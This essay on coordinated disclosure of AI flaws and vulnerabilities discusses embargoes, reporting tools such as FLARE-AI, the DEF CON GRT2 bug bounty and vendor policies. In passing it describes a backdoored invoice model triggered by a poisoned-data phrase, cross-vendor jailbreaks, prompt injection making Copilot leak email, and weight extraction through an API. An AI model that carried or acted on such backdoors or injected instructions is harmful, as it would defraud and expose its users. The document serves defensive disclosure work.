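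Manion also distinguishes vertical supply chains, in which one vendor produces a fix and the others pass it on, from horizontal ones, in which each vendor has to make its own. Meltdown and Spectre had features of both. The invoice flaw is mostly vertical, because everyone else starts from the developer's new weights, although each fine-tuner then has more work to do. A jailbreak that works on chatbots from six companies is horizontal. It needs six separate repairs, but the people to notify are few and easy to find, so it is a much better candidate for an embargo than the invoice flaw.

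### More people, less time

CERT/CC normally tells more vendors and other organisations than the processor makers did, and accepts that this makes a leak more likely. It sometimes shares information with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands to reach vendors abroad. Manion did not believe that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case, and suggested a more formal network.

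A simple calculation shows why the size of the group limits how long it can keep a secret. Suppose that each of $n$ parties has the same small chance $q$ of leaking in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in $t$ months is

$$1-(1-q)^{nt}.$$

With $q=0.2\%$, a secret shared among ten parties for six months has an 11% chance of leaking. With 100 parties, the chance is 70%, and they would have to publish after about 18 days to bring it back to 11%. At the same risk, ten times as many parties can keep the secret for only a tenth as long, which agrees with Manion's advice that broader cases need shorter embargoes.

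The risk that any one party leaks may be lower. Manion knew of only a few times, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, when an organisation had leaked what CERT/CC told it in confidence. But many of those cases presumably involved few vendors, so they are a poor guide to an embargo with hundreds of members. He doubted that a case as big as Meltdown and Spectre could stay secret through a long embargo, and information about those flaws had begun to appear in November 2017.

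A coordinator can also reduce the risk by waiting until shortly before the agreed date to tell a vendor whose policy is to publish quickly, or by not telling it at all. That protects other vendors' customers but puts that vendor's customers at greater risk. Manion calls fairness desirable but difficult, partly because a coordinator will almost inevitably miss somebody downstream.

With this many parties, it becomes hard to keep track of who has agreed to what, and Householder designed the Vultron protocol to address this problem. By 2022, cases with several vendors had become so common that he treated a single-vendor case as the simple version of the same process.

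Vultron keeps three records for each participant. The first tracks the report, which the participant has to validate, prioritise and eventually close. The second tracks the embargo, which participants can propose, negotiate, revise or end. The third tracks the case itself, using the six events from vendor awareness to observed attacks.

These records have to be separate because they can change independently. In the invoice example, the software company might accept that the report is valid but reject a three-month embargo. The developer might agree to the embargo but have no fix. A fine-tuner might not have answered. If a coordinator recorded only that the case was "open", none of this would be visible. If the phrase appeared on a public forum, the embargo would be over for everyone, but the work on the model would continue.

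Vultron can't force anyone to cooperate. Participants are free to join or leave an embargo, and Householder notes that managing one does not ensure that everyone publishes at the same time. Vultron also depends on someone having already identified the participants. Householder lists a directory for coordinated disclosure as future work, and its absence is the most obvious gap for open-weight models.

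### One report for several companies

People who find flaws in AI models also have trouble notifying everyone affected, because each company has its own reporting form. *FLARE-AI* surveys 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Three allow anonymous reports, nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. The table lists some of these systems, with the researchers' own in the last row.

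| System | Accepts reports about | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
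| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A researcher reporting one jailbreak to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC would have to complete at least 30 required fields on four forms. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many people will stop after the first report.

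Reporting a flaw only to the first company would matter less if that company told the others. According to the survey, all three companies in the table have some process for sharing or coordination, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or pass them to competitors. No company gains much by warning a rival, and the other companies may remain uninformed even when a process exists.

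FLARE-AI lets someone report a flaw to several recipients with one form. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some of the security researchers among them tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Because reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted details, the form has six required fields and shows the others only when they are relevant.

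The form's first three questions are whether harm has already happened, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For such material, the form directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting a normal submission, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions come next.

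The reporter then describes the system and the flaw. Developers had explained that a model's name is often not enough. For Anthropic's Claude, they also need the version, the mode and whether the person used the website, a programming interface or another company's product. The software then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. The reporter decides who gets the file, or can download it without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, which avoids creating a single collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

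Reports can go to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the reports and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also check other vendors' products for the same flaw, which is why McIlvenny argues for involving a coordinator.

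An example report in *FLARE-AI* supports her. It describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models by combining two features of the company's API. The report names only one company as the affected developer. Another company that offered the same two features might have the same flaw, and a coordinator who read the report could ask that company whether it does.

Her argument is strongest for horizontal cases like this, where CERT/CC can contact a modest number of well-known developers. It is weaker for the invoice program, because CERT/CC staff could guess that the flaw had spread to fine-tuned versions but would have no better list of the products than anyone else. The researchers leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning, programming interfaces or shared training data to future work. Some testers also had trouble with the researchers' form when a flaw affected several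 models, because it wasn't clear whether to select every model or just describe how widespread the flaw was.

Sending one report to everyone at once also risks breaking an embargo. Under Manion's approach, a coordinator might delay telling a vendor that would break it, but a reporter who selects ten companies from a list may not know their policies. The report can give the planned publication date and request an embargo, but the recipients haven't agreed to it, and somebody still has to negotiate. That is a good reason to send a sensitive report to the developer and CERT/CC first, even though the form makes it easy to include everyone.

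FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when its developers released it on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said that it was sending reports directly to only a few organisations and that they were still building connections to the others. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so a company legally required to report an incident still has to do so separately.

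### When is secrecy worth it?

CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* describes two extremes, telling everyone everything immediately and never telling anyone anything. Research at Carnegie Mellon found that neither is best for society. Academics who attack models tend towards full, immediate disclosure, but the terms of some companies' reward programmes restrict it. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers who use these programmes to tell OpenAI or Anthropic about jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and can't tell outsiders without the company's consent.

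There are good reasons to keep instructions for defeating those safeguards from the public. But if the same jailbreak works on another company's model, the researcher may be unable to warn that company unless the first company agrees. An exception for confidential reports to other affected developers, or to a coordinator, would remove this obstacle without making the jailbreak public.

Delaying disclosure is easiest to justify if the flaw isn't public and a small number of vendors can act on it soon. A jailbreak shared by six chatbots may well meet these conditions, because each company can add a filter within weeks. General attacks on image classifiers don't, because the methods are already public and no vendor can remove the weakness.

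AI may also be reducing the value of secrecy for ordinary software flaws. Stanley (2026) writes as a maintainer and vulnerability coordinator of large projects in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a security mailing list discussion. In an earlier message, quoted there by Jacob (2026), Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw that someone had found with a language model. If that is right, an embargo keeps the flaw from defenders more effectively than from attackers. The assumption won't hold for every flaw, but it favours short embargoes, particularly for flaws that took little effort to find.

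Another participant in the discussion asked people who publish flaws immediately to at least supply a possible patch. A researcher who finds a flaw in a model usually can't supply a patch, but can often suggest a mitigation. In the invoice case, advice to require a second approval for large payments would be more useful to a hospital than a detailed account of the poisoned data.

This suggests telling different people different things. The finder could give the phrase in confidence to the developer, the dataset maker and the few fine-tuners whose versions are most popular, since they need it for testing. Soon afterwards, the finder could publish a notice that names the base model and recommends the second approval without revealing the phrase. The hospital would still have to find out that its program contained the model, but its software supplier could check the program against the notice.

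Fraudsters would also learn from the notice that there was a phrase to look for, and they could search the public dataset for it. The developer might therefore have only a few weeks before somebody found it. That is probably too little time to retrain a large model, but enough for a software company to limit what its program can approve.

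## Should AI problems be reported as flaws instead of vulnerabilities?

The backdoor in the invoice model is easy to call a vulnerability, because a fraudster can use it to get paid. Other problems with AI have no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) mentions two incidents in which lawyers gave courts case law that chatbots had reportedly invented. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. But CERT/CC defines a vulnerability by the violation of a security policy, and an invented court case doesn't obviously violate one. A coordinator would therefore have no clear reason to take on a report about it.

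In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a separate process for problems like this, which they call flaws. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it depends on what the vendor has said the model is for.

They have two reasons for wanting a new term. First, users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, while a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable. Second, many important reports concern bias, which doesn't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. The first reason is weak against the SEI, since CERT/CC had already published a note in 2019 on a way past Cylance's antivirus software. The second is harder to answer because Spring and colleagues deliberately left fairness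 and equity out of their analysis.

### How flaw disclosure would run

The process would have five steps:

1. The vendor publishes an extended model card, a document that describes the whole system. It states the intent (what the system is for and how well it should perform) and the scope, which includes known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix in the next year.
2. A finder submits inputs, the outputs that the system should not have produced, and an argument that they contradict the card. One example is enough to submit.
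3. The vendor checks whether the examples support the report and whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can ask for more data, or reject the report because the examples are a biased sample.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data.
5. An accepted flaw goes into a public list modelled on CVE. The examples are kept for testing later versions, in case the flaw comes back.

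One of their sample cards is for a malware detector that promises to miss no more than 10% of malicious files. Suppose a finder gives it 200 such files and it misses 30. The promise allows for about 20, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200\times 0.1\times 0.9}\approx 4.2,$$

so a detector that just met it would miss 30 or more less than 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of a flaw, unless the finder really tested 2,000 files and left out 1,800 that the detector caught. Cattell and colleagues want the panel partly for disputes of this kind.

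The rule on scope fits the SEI's main case badly. Another sample card says that an image model is vulnerable to adversarial examples and that nobody should use it for sensitive applications. This warns customers who read the card, but it also puts any report of an adversarial example out of scope. VU#425163, CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, would be out of scope for every vendor with such a card. The CVE Program, by contrast, wants vulnerabilities to have identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

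A vendor can also avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't work with the card for a Mistral model that other developers are meant to adapt, because the card is too sparse. CERT/CC's definition handles this better because it includes implicit policies, such as the expectation that a bank will keep balances private even if it never promised to.

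Their answer is a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope even if the vendor never mentioned it. The panel could also recommend publishing a harmful problem that remains out of scope. This would help, but they don't say how many people are enough, and a vendor would have to agree to the clause.

### Two days at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers tried out parts of the process at Generative Red Team 2, an open-ended bug bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and answers. The organisers gave OLMo a model card with unachievable claims so that participants would have something to disprove.

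According to McGregor and colleagues, 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The judges asked whether a problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. They sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had shown one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic problem.

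AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that after half a day, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report that justified changing the card. They also added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that contradicted the card. They paid more than 20 of these smaller bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then ruled that jailbreaks could earn only the $500 bounty.

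AI Village, the group that hosted the event, gave a statistical reason for the higher standard of evidence. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a hacker needs on average only 100 guesses to find a failure. That is a good reason not to pay for every failure, but an attacker can make 100 guesses too, and would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the guesses were independent. If a single success reveals a patient's records, it doesn't matter much that the model behaved properly the other 99 times. The higher standard therefore suits promises about a model's usual behaviour but is too strict for security policies that an attacker needs to break only once.

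The small bounties kept people interested. One security engineer first submitted single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. He later learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule.

A policy researcher instead showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, sometimes with invented details, and that its model card could be read as supporting this use. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake, but they offer no measurements. OLMo itself did not change, so in the SEI's terms this is at most a mitigation, and it works only for people who know what the card says.

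Changing the model card was sensible here, because lawyers shouldn't rely on OLMo. But if strangers can use an email assistant to read private mail, its vendor can't fix the leak by declaring private mail an unsupported use.

While handling the reports, the judges also discovered a mistake in their own set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Spring and colleagues would place the mistake at the level of configuration, since somebody could correct it without retraining either model. Ordinary vulnerability handling suits such a problem very well, although the judges found it through a process meant for flaws.

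The event did not really test the independent panel, which Cattell and colleagues consider the main component of their proposal, because the judges came from the Allen Institute and from the UL Research Institutes, its partner in OLMo's safety programme. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but McGregor and colleagues don't report that outsiders ever overruled the judges. They do show how much work a panel would have, comparing each report to a small peer review. The judges had to consult legal experts and work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. A panel for a widely used model would need a broader range of experts, because the model's users would be more varied than the hackers at the event.

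AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes its process as the minimum set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. The paper calls its own process mostly untested.

### A common form and legal protection

Longpre and colleagues (2025) also prefer the word "flaw" in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, but they concentrate on helping outsiders report problems. Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI is one of the paper's 34 authors, by the Knight Institute's count. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises their proposals. They want a standard report form, with rules that require finders to protect users' privacy and do no harm. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith finders or ban their accounts. A disclosure centre would coordinate reports across the industry and keep a public record of how developers respond.

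Longpre says that finders either email a developer and hear nothing more, or post the flaw on social media. The proposed form led to FLARE-AI, which sends one report to several organisations. The case for a centre rests on much the same point as McIlvenny's case for involving CERT/CC, that models with similar training data or designs often share flaws. CERT/CC could do this work for security problems, but it has much less experience with racial bias in medical imaging, one of Stanford HAI's examples, and would need other experts to judge such a report.

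McIlvenny's involvement suggests that the SEI's approach is compatible with the broader term "flaw". Someone can report a flaw on a common form, and CERT/CC can then decide whether it is also a vulnerability.

### The case for one process

The main argument against a separate track is that problems should be judged by their outcome rather than their mechanism. If an attacker obtains customers' data, the vendor has a vulnerability, whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Piao and colleagues describe this view and find some support for it in vendors' policies. When these policies define an AI problem by the security goal at stake, as with unauthorised access to data, they almost always accept it.

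This rule is good for deciding whether to accept a report, and it agrees with CERT/CC's definition, but it is less helpful afterwards. Prompt injection is much harder to prevent than SQL injection, so the mechanism still affects what a coordinator can promise and how long secrecy makes sense. The rule also doesn't cover the lawyers' invented cases, because nobody violated a security policy.

Dempsey and Grotto made an early version of the argument in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper from November 2021. They argued that AI models are software, so everyone should assume that cybersecurity policies cover them unless there is a reason to think otherwise. One of their examples is an antivirus product that researchers fooled by adding strings from a popular video game to malicious files. A customer whose computer is infected has the same problem however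 the virus got through.

However, Dempsey (2021) warned in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that people had treated AI as exempt from existing rules for so long that many might not realise a general policy included it. He and Grotto therefore recommended that policies mention AI explicitly, at least in the short run. For example, CISA could state that AI was covered by its directive requiring federal agencies to have vulnerability disclosure policies. They limited their argument to deliberate attacks and called the treatment of unintentional failures a separate question.

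Experts reached a similar conclusion at a workshop that centres at Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022. The workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, lists several ways AI vulnerabilities differ from others. They are hard to patch, they depend on the training data in ways that are difficult to predict, and it is often unclear what counts as an attack. For example, wearing sunglasses makes face recognition less reliable, but people usually wear them for other reasons.

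The participants did not think these differences justified separate processes. They wanted security teams and machine-learning researchers to experiment with extending CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure to AI. Several also said that AI vulnerabilities may in some respects have more in common with algorithmic bias than with ordinary software bugs, which is in tension with the SEI's decision to set bias aside. Poor data can make a model both unfair and easy to fool, and fixing either problem may require retraining. But problems with the same cause don't have to be reported through the same process.

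These early statements aren't independent support for the SEI. Jonathan Spring commented on Dempsey and Grotto's draft, and he and Dempsey both helped organise the workshop.

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues take the opposite view and call the attempt to adapt existing processes "doomed to fail". They argue that others can't easily reproduce a flaw because companies keep models and data secret. They add that most attack techniques work on many models, and that it is often unclear who should take responsibility for a vulnerability.

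EchoLeak is a good counterexample to the first and last points. Researchers did not need Microsoft to publish its model to show that an email could make Copilot leak data, and Microsoft clearly owned the product and repaired it. The objection is much stronger for VU#425163, which has no owner and affects a whole family of models. So existing processes can fail for a technique and still work for a product that uses it.

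Bieringer and colleagues are equally critical of general reporting systems for AI. They examined a common reporting format from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and found that its 29 fields cover matters such as who was harmed but not the attacker or the weakness. A security team with only this information would struggle to defend other systems. Their argument therefore supports specialised AI security reporting, overseen by an independent body, rather than one broad category for every flaw.

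### What vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors chosen from nine product categories compiled by the market research company Gartner. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the standard files where websites publish security contacts. They found 168 policy documents and analysed in detail the policies of the 48 vendors that mentioned AI problems. Two researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed. The team also tracked changes in the policies up to August 2025.

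The survey first appeared as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. Its best-known percentages are easy to misread because they are calculated from only the policies that mention a problem, not from all vendors. The table gives the counts from the current version.

| Problem | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it | Share that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
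| Broken security goals, such as access to others' data | 29 mentions | 3 mentions | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Only three of the 264 vendors (about 1%) explicitly accept jailbreaks, and only eight explicitly reject them. The survey's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but one policy out of seven is 14%. With numbers this small, one company rewriting its policy could change the result considerably.

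The survey divides the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors say how they handle AI problems, although eight of them, including OpenAI, offer only a separate channel without rewards. Another 115 are "silent", meaning they accept security reports or at least list a contact but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", a slightly misleading label, since 96 have no reporting channel for any vulnerability and only seven specifically refuse AI reports.

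A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its disclosure policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI section in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. This supports the view that ordinary policies can cover AI. But Dempsey's worry also looks justified, because four years after his article 82% of the vendors still didn't mention AI, and a finder can't tell in advance which of them would fix such a flaw.

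At the time of the survey, Google excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason is sound in the SEI's terms if the user gains no access to anyone else's data or machine. The second is weaker, since a flaw can be a vulnerability without having a complete fix, and a bounty can pay for reports that make attacks harder. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion and expanded its bounty to improve its safeguards. Google does accept reports of abuse risks through a separate programme, so its exclusion is partly a decision about which team should handle such reports.

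### What depends on the word

Calling a problem a vulnerability can create a duty to fix it. Spring and colleagues explained that for US civilian agencies in 2020, this duty in practice came with a CVE identifier. An identifier from a separate list of flaws would not have created the duty, and ordinary scanners would not have checked for that identifier. Losing the duty and the scans is serious if a vendor has released a patch. Without a patch, the agency loses less, and its staff avoid a deadline they can't meet. Such deadlines were one of the CERT/CC analysts' concerns.

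Finders are also more likely to be paid for a vulnerability than for a flaw. Piao and colleagues found public reward information for AI vulnerabilities in 33 bug bounties. Twenty paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less. The separate channels for AI problems offered no rewards. The DEF CON event shows that a vendor can pay for flaws too, but its organisers had to revise their prices within hours to avoid spending the fund on easy jailbreaks.

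The effect on legal protection is less certain. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly concerns access without permission, and many attacks on AI don't require it because anyone may type a question into a chatbot. But the law also forbids damaging a computer without permission, and its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a system. The workshop's participants saw no need to change the law and preferred to see how courts applied it.

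In the meantime, a finder's protection depends largely on the vendor's promises. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour, a promise to protect good-faith researchers, in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. A promise that covers only "security vulnerabilities" may not protect someone who tests a hiring model for bias, even if that person uses the same methods as a security researcher. "Flaw" is clearly the better word here, provided the vendor uses it in the promise itself and not just on the reporting form.

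"Flaw" also covers the harms that Spring and colleagues set aside. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came largely from news coverage, which probably overstates the share of harms that make good stories. Even so, the difference is large, and a narrower definition of "vulnerability" does not help the people affected. The SEI was entitled to leave these harms out of a paper on security, but somebody still has to receive reports of them.

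A hiring model can have a flaw, a vulnerability or both. If it ranks women lower because it learned from old hiring data, it has a flaw but no attacker. If an applicant can move a CV to the top by hiding text in it, the model has a vulnerability. If someone poisons the training data so that the model ranks women lower, both words apply. A rejected applicant gets the same letter whether the bias came from old data or from an attack, and can't be expected to know which to report. It therefore makes sense to accept all such reports as flaws and let specialists decide which are vulnerabilities, as long as the form also asks for any signs of an attack.
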